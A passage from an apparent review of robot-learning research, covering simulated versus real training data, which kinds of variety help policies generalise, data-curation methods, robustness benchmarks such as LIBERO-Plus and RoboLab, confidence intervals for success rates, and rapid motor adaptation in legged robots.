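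The researchers then gave π0.5 unfamiliar objects to put in the bowl and, in a separate test, changed the arm's starting position. Success fell sharply for the policy trained only on real demonstrations and fell least for the one that had practised in simulation. More real data of the same kind did not close the gap in the drawer task, where a policy with 20 real demonstrations and simulated practice opened the drawer more often than one with 200 real demonstrations and no simulation.

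*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used no real-world demonstrations. A humanoid robot performed three tasks: walking to a table and putting a banana in a basket, squatting to pick up a hat and placing it on a cabinet, and carrying a basket of fruit past a cabinet door that it had to close with its foot. A person steered a simulated robot through each task 15 times. Software adapted these demonstrations to other layouts, ran them in the simulator and kept the successful ones. The physical robot then attempted each task 20 times.

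| Training data per task | Successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 28 (46.7%) |
| 100 simulated | 26 (43.3%) |
| 800 simulated | 40 (66.7%) |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 (53.3%) |

Policies trained on equal numbers of simulated and real demonstrations did about equally well. Simulation did better only with eight times as many demonstrations, and because there were so few trials, the true advantage could be anything from about 3 to 37 points. Nobody trained a policy on 800 real demonstrations, so the result can't show that simulated data are better, only that they are easier to get in bulk.

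Simulation also saves less time than it appears to. By Yang and colleagues' timings, generating 800 simulated demonstrations of the banana task takes about nine hours on eight graphics processors, and a person could record about 330 real ones in that time. Building the simulated room took another seven hours, though it served all three tasks. The main advantage is that the computers can run overnight without anyone to steer a robot or put the banana back.

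### Which kinds of variety matter

The comparisons above change the amount of data along with its source. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, held the amount fixed. Every policy trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones, but the researchers chose which features of the simulator varied from one demonstration to the next. Their study ran more than 10,000 trials on a physical two-armed robot, with changes in the tablecloth, lamps, objects, clutter and positions. These are the averages over five tasks:

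| What varied in the simulator | Success on the physical robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Clutter | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Variety alone multiplied the success rate by five. The type of variety also mattered a great deal, and changes of geometry helped more than changes of appearance. If the table is always the same height, a policy can lower the gripper by the same distance every time without using the image. This shortcut fails if the real table is a centimetre higher. When the height varies, the policy has to judge it from the camera image. Jin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that spatial variation ties the robot's movements more closely to its vision. This explanation also fits the failures of Xie and colleagues' robot, whose head had been at the same angle in every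 demonstration.

Visual variety in the training data also matters when the test changes how the scene looks. Fang and colleagues removed one kind of variety at a time from their recordings of people. Without varied backgrounds, success at stacking bowls on an unfamiliar tablecloth fell from 80% to 20%. They made the background uniform by discarding the recordings with other tablecloths, and the smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

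Their simulator added a different kind of variety by also placing bowls outside the three-by-three grid used in the real demonstrations and the recordings of people. A policy trained without simulated data completed about 61% of the task's steps when the bowls were inside the grid but only 24% when they were outside it. With simulated data, it completed about 60% outside the grid. The two sources may have worked so well together because each varied something the other left fixed.

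Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they changed the robot's starting point in the banana and hat tasks. In the banana task, they also moved the pick-up and put-down locations and tried a different pairing of object and destination. A policy trained on simulated demonstrations that covered these changes succeeded in 69 of 100 trials, while a policy trained on real demonstrations from the original layout succeeded in 23. The changes were new only to the second policy, so the result shows the value of covering a condition in advance but provides little evidence about conditions new to both policies.

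Data from more places does not help if each place comes with its own task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained on large datasets combined from many laboratories. It traced the models' shortcuts to little variety within each laboratory's data and large differences between laboratories. Suppose one laboratory records only cups on a white table and another only drawers on a wooden one. A policy can then tell from the table what to do and ignore its instructions. Adding fifty more laboratories of this kind would not break the link between table and task. In the earlier calculation, new kitchens ruled out the floor rule only because the robot did the same job in all of them. The paper recommends collecting data that overlaps between sources, and reports that carefully chosen edits to existing data could also weaken the shortcuts.

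*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) distinguishes variety in tasks, robots and demonstrators. In the early training of a general model, a wider range of tasks helped more than additional demonstrations of each task. A wider range of robots was optional, because a model trained on good data from one robot could transfer efficiently to others.

Variety is therefore the best-supported benefit of real-world data, but it doesn't have to come from the real world. It has to cover the features that will change in use and break the links between irrelevant cues and the right action. A simulator can do both quickly when engineers know what to vary. In *SkillWeaver* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one process assembles about 340 simulated scenes per minute, and software agents had produced 39,100 demonstrations in 14,100 scenes. Data from people's homes is still better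 when engineers don't know what will vary.

### How faithful the data must be

Variety was not enough for Jin and colleagues' best policy trained by imitation, which still failed in more than 60% of trials. Shi and colleagues' simulator matched the real table's layout and the camera's viewpoint but not the materials or lighting. A version of π0.5 that learned to put objects in a bowl only in this simulator succeeded in 6.3% of trials on the physical arm. Adding variety, with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds chosen at random, raised this only to 10.9%.

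Yang and colleagues' simulator was far more faithful. They photographed the test room with a smartphone, built a three-dimensional reconstruction from the pictures, and used it as the background in the robot's simulated camera images. After training on 100 simulated demonstrations of the banana task, the robot completed the task in 3 of 20 trials with ordinary computer graphics and in 7 with the reconstruction. It reached the table almost every time in both cases, but it picked up the banana in 3 trials with ordinary graphics and in 10 with the reconstruction. Policies trained "without real robot data" therefore still depended on detailed real data about the place where they were used.

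A small experiment in the same study comes closest to isolating the effect of the images. The researchers recorded 25 real demonstrations with the banana on the lower part of the table and 25 simulated ones with it on the upper part. A policy trained on both sets succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the physical robot and filmed them. A policy trained on the same movements, with the real images in place of the simulated ones, succeeded in all 10 trials. This suggests that the first policy failed because of the simulated images rather than the simulated movements. With only ten trials per policy, however, the difference could be due to chance.

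The mismatch in images may also explain why, in the last row of the humanoid table, successes fell from 40 to 32 when 100 real demonstrations were added to 800 simulated ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that the visual differences between the two sources interfered with learning. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it does not support the idea that adding some real data always helps. In the pushing trials that Wei, Agarwal and colleagues ran in Russ Tedrake's group at MIT, more real data raised the best performance that co-training could reach. Shi and colleagues found that adding simulated demonstrations helped least where real ones already worked well. For π0.5 in the bowl task, success fell from 71.9% to 68.8% when simulated demonstrations were added. The best mixture seems to depend on the task and on how well each source covers it.

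How realistic a simulator must be also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic lighting and shadows improved success, but only marginally beyond a medium setting. Unrealistic gravity and friction did less harm than poor graphics. In pushing trials by Tedrake's group, accurate physics seemed to matter more than accurate appearance. The difference makes sense because friction affects how a pushed object slides, whereas a cup held firmly in a gripper moves with the gripper.

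Videos of people show what the real world looks like, but human bodies differ from the robot's. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested how much this difference limits the videos' usefulness for training. People wore cameras while they did tasks, and software estimated their hand movements. The researchers then trained π0.5 on equal parts of these recordings and robot data for similar tasks.

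Two of the tests took place in a home that did not appear in the robot data. Adding three hours of human recordings per task raised success at tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. In another test, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human recordings showed people sorting them by colour. Sorting accuracy rose from 57%, roughly what random placement gives, to 78%. Models whose earlier training had covered too few scenes, tasks and types of robot gained little or nothing from the same recordings.

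The people had recorded the tidying in the same home where the robot would work, so these results are evidence for faithful data as well as for human video. Unlike Figure's 30 homes, this home was not new to the model. A comparison with three hours of recordings from other homes would show how much the location mattered. In a similar comparison with robot data, Black and colleagues found that training on data from 104 other locations worked as well as training on data from the test rooms.

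The need for broad robot training helps explain why recordings of people added so little by themselves in Fang and colleagues' experiment. Their policies had no earlier robot training, so they could learn how a robot moves only from the real demonstrations. Simulated demonstrations supplied that knowledge. The researchers also replaced half of the human recordings with ones in which people gripped the bowls from other sides. The robot continued to grip as in its own demonstrations, and success fell only from 75% to 65%, a drop that could be due to chance. It had apparently learned mainly how to interpret the scene from people, and how to act in it from robot data.

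So the training data must be faithful to what the cameras will see, how the robot's body moves and, for tasks such as pushing, how objects respond, but no single source has to provide all of this. The evidence does not support a general rule that the recordings must come from a physical robot in the place where it will work.

### Practice and mistakes

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own mistakes, which demonstrations usually don't contain. In Jin and colleagues' study, a policy that had copied 100 demonstrations per task in an unvaried simulator succeeded in 5.6% of physical trials. Trial-and-error practice in the same simulator raised this to 33.4%, close to the 37.8% that a slightly different model achieved with fully varied demonstrations and no practice. Practice in a varied simulator raised success to 42.8%, higher than with practice or variety alone.

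Practice also adds data, which could itself explain the benefit, so Shi and colleagues tried to control for the amount of data. They trained two versions of π0.5 to open a drawer, both with the same 20 real demonstrations and about the same amount of simulated experience. One version copied recordings of a policy that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning, while the other practised the task itself. The version that copied opened the real drawer in 20% of trials, and the version that practised opened it in 65%.

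The theory of compounding error predicts this result, since the recordings contain only situations that a skilled policy reaches. But the two versions also learned by different rules, since only the second received a reward that distinguished good actions from bad ones. In a similar comparison on the easier task of putting an object in a bowl, copying succeeded 75% of the time and practice 81.3%, a gap that chance could explain. The benefit of practice may be largest where a small error, such as a gripper slipping off a handle, ruins the attempt.

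The robots made these mistakes in a simulator, so the results support the claim that robots benefit from experiencing their own mistakes, but not that the experience must be physical. Real data were still necessary in Shi and colleagues' trials. They kept training the policy to reproduce the real demonstrations during simulated practice, and success on the physical robot fell substantially without this training. None of these studies compares simulated practice with the same amount of physical practice, so they don't show whether a robot learns anything more from mistakes on a real drawer.

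### Noise, and demonstrators who disagree

Experiments with Jin and colleagues' simulator provide some evidence on noise. They compared policies trained with a camera position that changed once per demonstration and policies trained with one that changed over the same range in every image, as if the camera were shaking. Average success on the physical robot was 20.8% with one change per demonstration and 26.7% with changes in every image. For backgrounds, the figures were 15.4% and 21.0%, and for lighting there was almost no difference. Changes in every image make the irrelevant features useless as a guide to the next action, but they also show the policy many more camera positions and backgrounds, so the gain could come from variety as much as from noise.

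The noise in human demonstrations is less helpful. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* found that differences between demonstrators, especially in speed, can hurt learning. If one person moves the gripper 10 millimetres where another moves it 30, the policy can't infer from the image which movement to copy. A method that corrected for these differences improved performance by 15%, about the same gain as training on 2.5 times as much data. Variation in strategy can help if one strategy works when another fails, but variation in speed mostly gives the policy more to imitate without making it more robust.

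One response is to filter the demonstrations, and that requires a way to score them. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, used the mutual information between the states S in a dataset and the actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) how unpredictable they remain once the state is known. A good dataset contains many different actions, each of which makes sense given the situation. The contribution of a single step is

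log₂ [p(a | s) / p(a)]

which is positive if the state makes the action more likely than usual. A demonstration's score is the average over its steps.

Suppose a cup is on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, and demonstrators reach towards the correct side 90% of the time. Each side accounts for half of all reaches, so a correct reach scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85. A reach to the wrong side scores log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.3, and its demonstration becomes a candidate for removal. If everyone always reached to the left, every reach would score 0, because the recordings, though consistent, would not show how the action depends on the cup's position.

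Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the researchers can't count how often an action follows a state. Instead, they compress states and actions into short lists of numbers and estimate the probabilities from each example's nearest neighbours. On a standard set of simulated tasks, policies trained on the filtered data did 5 to 10% better, and filtering also helped on physical robots.

Filtering for consistency in this way could discard useful examples, including the few recoveries that the recordings contain. For example, a demonstrator who saves a tipping cup makes a movement that appears nowhere else in the data. If the compressed description misses the tilt, the rescue looks like an inconsistent way of handling an upright cup and gets a low score.

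In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead judge demonstrations by their effect on the policy's success. They first run a trained policy and record which attempts succeed. For each demonstration, they then estimate how giving it slightly more weight in training would have changed the policy's actions. The demonstration scores well if the change would have made the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. On some simulated tasks, less than a third of the data was enough to train a policy that matched the best available. On physical robots, the method could also pick out demonstrations that taught a shortcut and those that showed a more robust strategy. It needs trials under the relevant conditions, because scores based only on attempts under one lamp contain no information about which demonstrations would help under another.

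A simulated demonstration can complete its task and still be poor training data. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generate 100 simulated demonstrations each for the banana and hat tasks, and kept only those that met the same standards for success, stability and collisions as their own. Policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 40 physical trials, compared with 17 of 40 for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations from the researchers' own method.

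Noise is thus the part of real-world experience with the weakest evidence for improving robustness. Deliberate jolts that a demonstrator corrects can help, and shaking a simulated camera may help too. But researchers have mostly removed or modelled the unplanned noise in real recordings, such as mislabelled grasps in homes or differences in demonstrators' speeds. They can remove this noise and still train in many real places, provided the filter keeps the unusual rooms and the recoveries.

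## Stress tests of trained vision systems and robot policies

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the training data and kept the test the same. In a stress test, they take a trained system and change the test conditions, for example by moving a camera or dimming a lamp. Trained systems usually differ in their data, design and size all at once, so stress tests can show how much performance falls, but rarely which part of the training was responsible.

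### Damaged photographs and new photographs

Researchers stress-tested image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a photograph, well before they tested robot policies. These tests use two kinds of change. In a synthetic corruption, software alters an existing photograph, for example by adding blur, grain or artificial fog. A natural shift uses new photographs from other places, other cameras or unusual angles. Synthetic corruptions are easy to produce, and they allow precise comparisons because the experimenter has the same photograph with and without the damage. A natural shift changes many things at once, and nobody has a full list of them.

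Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. A classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on new ones too, without being any more robust. To allow for this, they measured what they called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_usual(f))

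Here acc_usual and acc_new are the accuracy of classifier f on the usual test and on the new photographs, and β gives the typical accuracy on the new photographs for classifiers with the same acc_usual. Suppose classifiers that get 76% on the usual test typically get 63% on the new photographs. A classifier that gets 76% on the usual test and 68% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points.

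Classifiers that handled synthetic corruptions well were often little or no better under natural shifts, and most techniques for improving robustness did not help with natural shifts either. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of photographs, which helped in several cases, though much of the accuracy gap remained.

Taori and colleagues classed simulated weather as a synthetic corruption. A driving system that copes with artificial fog in a recorded image may still fail in real fog, which also wets the lens and reflects the headlights. Training on one corruption may not protect against similar ones. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of distortion recognised images with that distortion better than people did, but did very badly with other kinds. For example, training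 on scattered black and white pixels did not prepare a network for uniform noise, which looks like even grain.

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match internet images with their captions. It was far more robust to natural distribution shifts than earlier classifiers, but it differed from them in several ways, so the reason for its robustness was unclear. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the range of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text at test time, and the training objective. The wider range of images was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing.

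This is good evidence that variety helps, and it comes from natural shifts rather than artificial damage. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the images came from all over the internet and not from any place where the system would be used.

### Changing one factor at a time

A perturbation benchmark is a stress test for robot policies. Researchers train a policy under standard conditions, measure its success, then change one factor, such as the light, the camera position or the wording of the instruction, and measure again. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines the allowed changes as those in which the distribution of observations, p(x), differs between training and test, but the right action for a given observation, p(y | x), stays the same.

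The benchmark has 20 simulated tasks and varies 14 factors in them. Four of the five policies tested learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded without any of these changes. The fifth relied on a large language model and needed no demonstrations. Changing a single factor typically cut the success rate by 30 to 50%, and changing all of them together cut it by at least 75%. Clutter, object colour and light colour did the most harm.

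Moving the cameras hardly reduced the performance of two of the policies. Both act on a three-dimensional model of the scene built from colour and depth images, so their input depends much less on camera position. New colours and clutter still reduced their performance. One policy that uses two-dimensional images performed well in clutter, possibly because its visual network was trained on 4.5 million real photographs, many of cluttered scenes.

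Pumacay and colleagues also trained one of the three-dimensional policies with all the changes present. With standard training, it had succeeded in 34.5% of standard trials and 6.4% of fully altered ones. Training on altered scenes raised its success rate in fully altered trials by 21.1 percentage points, which closed three quarters of the gap. The researchers find this disappointing and suggest that the altered tasks are simply harder. It is still one of the few results in this literature that link robustness to a known difference in training.

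The same type of policy also learned four tasks on a physical arm, from five real demonstrations of each. When the researchers changed the object's colour, the policy's success rate fell by 82.6%. When they changed its size, the success rate rose by 4.3%, probably by chance. The demonstrations were real, but they came from one laboratory under standard conditions and did not train the policy to ignore colour. Across factors and tasks, the simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in the results on the physical arm (R² = 0.614).

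### The LIBERO tests

Many developers of vision-language-action models report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023, where success rates above 95% have become common. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's tests repeat the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score well by repeating movements it has memorized.

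Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing seven factors one at a time. Under standard conditions, the models succeeded in 76.5 to 97.6% of trials. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| What changed | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Starting position of the arm | 60 | 45 | 88 |
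| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Layout of objects | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

As in the trials with physical arms, geometry mattered more than appearance. Not all of the loss is brittleness, because some of the camera changes were large. Although some tests turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, others doubled its distance or moved it as much as 75 degrees around the scene. By contrast, changing the arm's starting position left the rest of the scene looking the same, yet every model lost at least 45 points. Demonstrations that always begin from one posture contain few examples of how to reach the cup from another, so the policy is in an unfamiliar position from its first step.

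The wide range within each row reflects differences between the models' sensors as well as their training. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of the OpenVLA-OFT model. The version with a second camera on the robot's wrist lost 37 points when the main camera moved, and the version without one lost 79. When they simulated a sensor failure by replacing the main camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3% of trials. Success fell almost to zero when both images were black. A second sensor can provide robustness that varied training data did not give these models, as long as the same change doesn't affect both sensors.

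### When a stable score is a bad sign

Rewording the instructions did little harm because OpenVLA-OFT was hardly using them. Fei and colleagues tested this by removing the instruction altogether. On one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, the model did about as well with no instruction as with one. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce in place of the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

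Zhou and colleagues found the same thing in other tests. Models carried out nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. When told to pick up the salad dressing, they picked up a can of soup that stood in its place, and if the spot was empty, they closed the gripper on nothing. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it failed when a single instruction combined the two.

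A robust policy has to act the same when an irrelevant cue changes and act differently when the task changes. A policy that ignores its surroundings will score well on a benchmark that changes only irrelevant cues, so the benchmark also needs tests where the right action is different.

Moving an object tests a robot policy because the robot has to reach somewhere else. In *LIBERO-PRO*, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, fell to zero once the object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes when the object had moved by up to about 0.4 units. On one set of tasks with objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models never succeeded.

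π0 did much better in *LIBERO-Plus*, with 70.4% under changes of layout. The two results are compatible, since that category combines moved objects with added clutter, which hardly affected π0, and the sizes of the movements differ. A headline such as "from 90% to zero" therefore depends partly on how far the designers chose to move things. A curve of success against the size of the change would be more informative than a single figure.

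These failures are also hard to interpret as evidence about real-world data, because OpenVLA and π0 had learned from large collections of real robot recordings before they trained on LIBERO's narrow set of simulated demonstrations. Either the real recordings never taught them to look for the object, or training on the simulated demonstrations overwrote what they had learned, and the benchmark results don't show which.

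### Changes in combination

Homes rarely change one thing at a time. Fei and colleagues measured what happens when two changes coincide, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ of all successes. Their measure, a covariance, then simplifies to

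Δ = p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁

If Δ is zero, the second change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the first is present. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% with either a moved camera or a dim lamp. Each change leaves two thirds of the successes, so if Δ is zero, the policy should succeed 40% of the time with both. A negative Δ means that it succeeds less often than that.

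OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse when several factors changed together than multiplying its single-factor results would predict. Tests of single factors, even when multiplied together, therefore overestimate how well a policy will perform in a room where the lamp, the tablecloth and the camera angle are all different.

### What training on the changes achieves

Fei and colleagues used the software behind their benchmark to produce more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Two newer systems have since been tested on the same benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, a model trained only on standard LIBERO data. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change.

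| Success rate on LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Starting position of the arm | 21.7% | 30.3% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| All seven factors | 67.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 87.8% |

Training on varied scenes almost eliminated OpenVLA-OFT's sensitivity to camera changes, which agrees with what Jin and colleagues found when they varied the camera in their simulator. But the same software generated the training and test scenes, so the result shows that training on a particular kind of change helps with that change, not that variety helps in general. The extra demonstrations also increased the amount of training data, which may explain part of the improvement. Even after this training, the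 model failed in about 70% of trials when the arm started in a different position.

By October 2026, ΔWAM had nearly solved that problem. The ΔWAM paper attributes the gain to a training method that gives more weight to errors in the directions where the robot's actions have most effect. The model remained weak under camera changes, and its success rate was only 58.4% when the layout of objects changed. π0.5, its strongest competitor, scored 2.1 points lower across all seven factors combined. The best models on this benchmark thus no longer typically collapse as the 2025 studies described, but a model with a high average can still fail about four times in ten on a single factor.

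### Policies trained on real data

The policies in the LIBERO tests finished their training in a simulator. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) instead tested policies whose robot training ended with DROID, a large collection of recordings made with one type of physical arm outside staged scenes. Its simulator is used only for testing, and has realistic images and camera positions that match those of the real arm. The 120 tasks involve picking up and placing household objects.

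π0.5 did best, with 28.0% of trials. The others were π0-FAST (15.5%), Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 (7.2%), π0 (5.0%) and a policy based on the image-and-text model PaliGemma (3.4%). When the instructions became vaguer, π0.5 fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. It often got part of the way: on the most complex tasks, it finished only 13.5% of the time but earned 44% of the available points for intermediate steps.

Part of the failure could come from the simulated images, which these policies had never trained on. That can't fully explain π0.5's failure, because it did well with the same images on two easy tasks (putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, in a bowl). The researchers used those two tasks to vary one factor at a time.

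| What changed | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Object up to 10 cm away from its usual place | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Object up to 30 cm away | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera | 60% | 25% | 10% |

Only π0.5 was robust to lighting, with 90 to 100% success, although the study describes its models in general this way. All three policies were trained on the same real recordings in their final stage, so real data alone doesn't guarantee robustness to lighting. The policies also differ in their design and earlier training, and the test doesn't show which of these differences made π0.5 robust.

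The wrist camera helped policies succeed in *LIBERO-Plus*, where only the main camera moved. In this test, the wrist camera itself shifts, and the policies miss because they rely heavily on its close view for the final approach. An extra sensor protects a robot against problems with its other sensors, but it can also be knocked out of place.

To check whether simulated scores carry over to real robots, the researchers compared them with results from RoboArena, a shared programme of physical trials. The four policies tested in both ranked in the same order. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The match supports the simulated ranking of the policies, but not the size of any particular loss.

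*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both types of test in one benchmark, with 42 simulated tasks, 18 physical ones and 30 policies. Twelve of the simulated tasks measure robustness to new backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter, with up to 25 extra objects on the table. The demonstrations for these tasks show only standard scenes, but developers also receive 100 recordings of simple, unrelated pick-and-place movements in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting and clutter. A policy can do well only if it transfers what it learned about visual variety from these recordings to the tested tasks. Such transfer would make varied training data much easier to collect. The organizers fix the lighting and layout in the physical tests so that every policy faces the same conditions. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out much of the change that a robot would meet in a home.

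### How much a success rate can tell

Many claims about robustness rest on few physical trials, so chance can produce large differences in results. When introducing RoboLab, NVIDIA gave the example of a policy that succeeds in 63 of 70 trials (90%). The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 80.5–95.9%. With 1,030 trials and the same success rate, the interval narrows to 88.0–91.8%.

These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact probabilities of each number of successes. The lower limit is the true success rate p at which 63 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

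Σ C(70, k) p^k (1 − p)^(70 − k) = 0.025, summed from k = 63 to 70

The upper limit is the rate at which 63 or fewer would be equally rare. A policy with a true rate of 81% or 95% could therefore produce this result by chance.

For quick checks, half the width of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many trials. With ten trials, a common number for one task on a physical robot, Yang and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 30 points either way for a success rate near 50%. With a hundred trials, it is about 10 points.

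A robustness claim compares two uncertain rates. By the same approximation, an observed fall from 90% to 85% needs about 330 trials under each condition to be distinguishable from chance, while ten per condition are enough for a fall from 90% to 30%. Small physical studies can therefore detect a collapse in performance, but they can't show that a change in conditions did no harm.

The interval also covers only chance variation between repeated trials under the same conditions. Seventy trials in one kitchen can give a fair estimate of a robot's performance there, but almost no information about its performance in kitchens generally. Seven trials in each of ten kitchens would take more work to arrange but would measure robustness much better. LIBERO-Plus similarly covers many conditions, with 10,030 altered tasks, and *RoboSeed* ran each of them once.

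### How far demonstrated skills transfer

A benchmark covers only the tasks its designers chose. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, takes a wider view by reviewing the best available demonstration or deployment of each of 14 practical tasks, from assembling furniture to delivering food. It examines how reliable and fast the robots were, what they cost, and whether anyone had shown the skill in new places or with new objects.

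They judged that four of the tasks, three forms of navigation and picking goods in warehouses, had reached at least pilot use in the real world. They argue that navigation is more forgiving because a robot can cross a room 10 cm off course but can't grasp a glass with the same error. Warehouse picking works because companies can arrange the building around the robot. In both cases, the designers succeeded without a policy that could handle every change, partly by reducing the shift or its consequences.

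Rivière and Denain found almost no evidence of transfer in household tasks, and they cite Figure's dishwasher demonstration as an example. Physical Intelligence's robot could open a lock, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

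Laundry folding and tidying were the exceptions. A later Physical Intelligence model, π0.6, could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, and 75% with harder items such as jeans. The evidence for tidying was π0.5's work in unfamiliar homes.

Rivière and Denain suspect that a new location may be an easier test than an object in an unfamiliar state. Most demonstrations use objects in the same few states, so they don't show whether a robot that can load an empty dishwasher could also load a nearly full one or scrub off food that had dried overnight. Figure's later test in 30 homes added many new places but no new kinds of chore.

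## Trials of robots that adapt during use

The stress tests mostly measured how well a policy performs immediately after a change. With online adaptation, a robot may do badly at first and then improve. Roboticists study adaptation at three timescales. Within a fraction of a second, a robot can infer from its own recent movements how slippery the ground is or how heavy its load is. Over seconds or minutes, it can adjust a few numbers in its controller or try different ways of moving. Over hours or days, engineers can retrain the policy on data recorded while the robot was working.

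Retraining requires experience from the place where the robot is used, but faster kinds of adaptation may not, because a robot can learn to adapt in a simulator and then use that skill in places it has never been.

### Estimating the ground from half a second of movement

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) taught a 12 kg four-legged robot to adapt as it walked, without a camera. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has two training phases, both in simulation.

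In the first phase, the policy receives information that no real robot would have. The simulator supplies 17 numbers, e, which describe the weight and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A network μ compresses them into eight numbers, z, and the policy π uses these to choose the next joint positions:

z = μ(e) and a = π(x, a′, z)

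Here x is what the robot senses of its own body, a′ is its previous action and a is its new one. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so z describes the conditions by how the robot should walk in them.

A real robot can't directly measure the friction of a muddy path, but the load and the ground affect how far its knee moves when the policy commands a certain angle. In the second phase, another network learns to estimate z from the last half second of movements and commands. The true z is available in the simulator, so training only has to reduce the difference between the estimate and the true value.

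As in DAgger, the examples had to include the learner's own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the simulated robot walk using the network's estimates, which were useless at first, and recorded the true z at each step. The two phases took about 27 hours in total on an ordinary desktop computer.

None of the training data came from the physical robot. Kumar and colleagues argue that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data might be impractical, because a robot that can't yet walk on rocks will fall on them and break.

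They tested several policies in simulated conditions slightly more extreme than those in training:

| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Knows the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Trained to walk without information about the conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates friction, load and so on directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its estimating network | 52.1% |

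The last row exaggerates the benefit of adaptation, because that policy had learned to rely on z and then had to do without it. The policy that scored 62.4% is a fairer comparison, because it never had z. It had to use one compromise for all conditions and became very cautious.

On the physical robot, however, Kumar and colleagues compared the full method only with the manufacturer's controller and a version without the estimating network. They usually ran five indoor trials of each, but stopped after two if a method failed badly, to protect the robot. With adaptation, the robot could carry up to 12 kg, which was its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. The version without the estimating network rarely fell, but it stopped making progress with loads above 8 kg. With plastic over its feet, the adapting robot crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, the estimate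 of z changed when the feet began to slip and did not change back, while the gait returned to roughly its normal rhythm.

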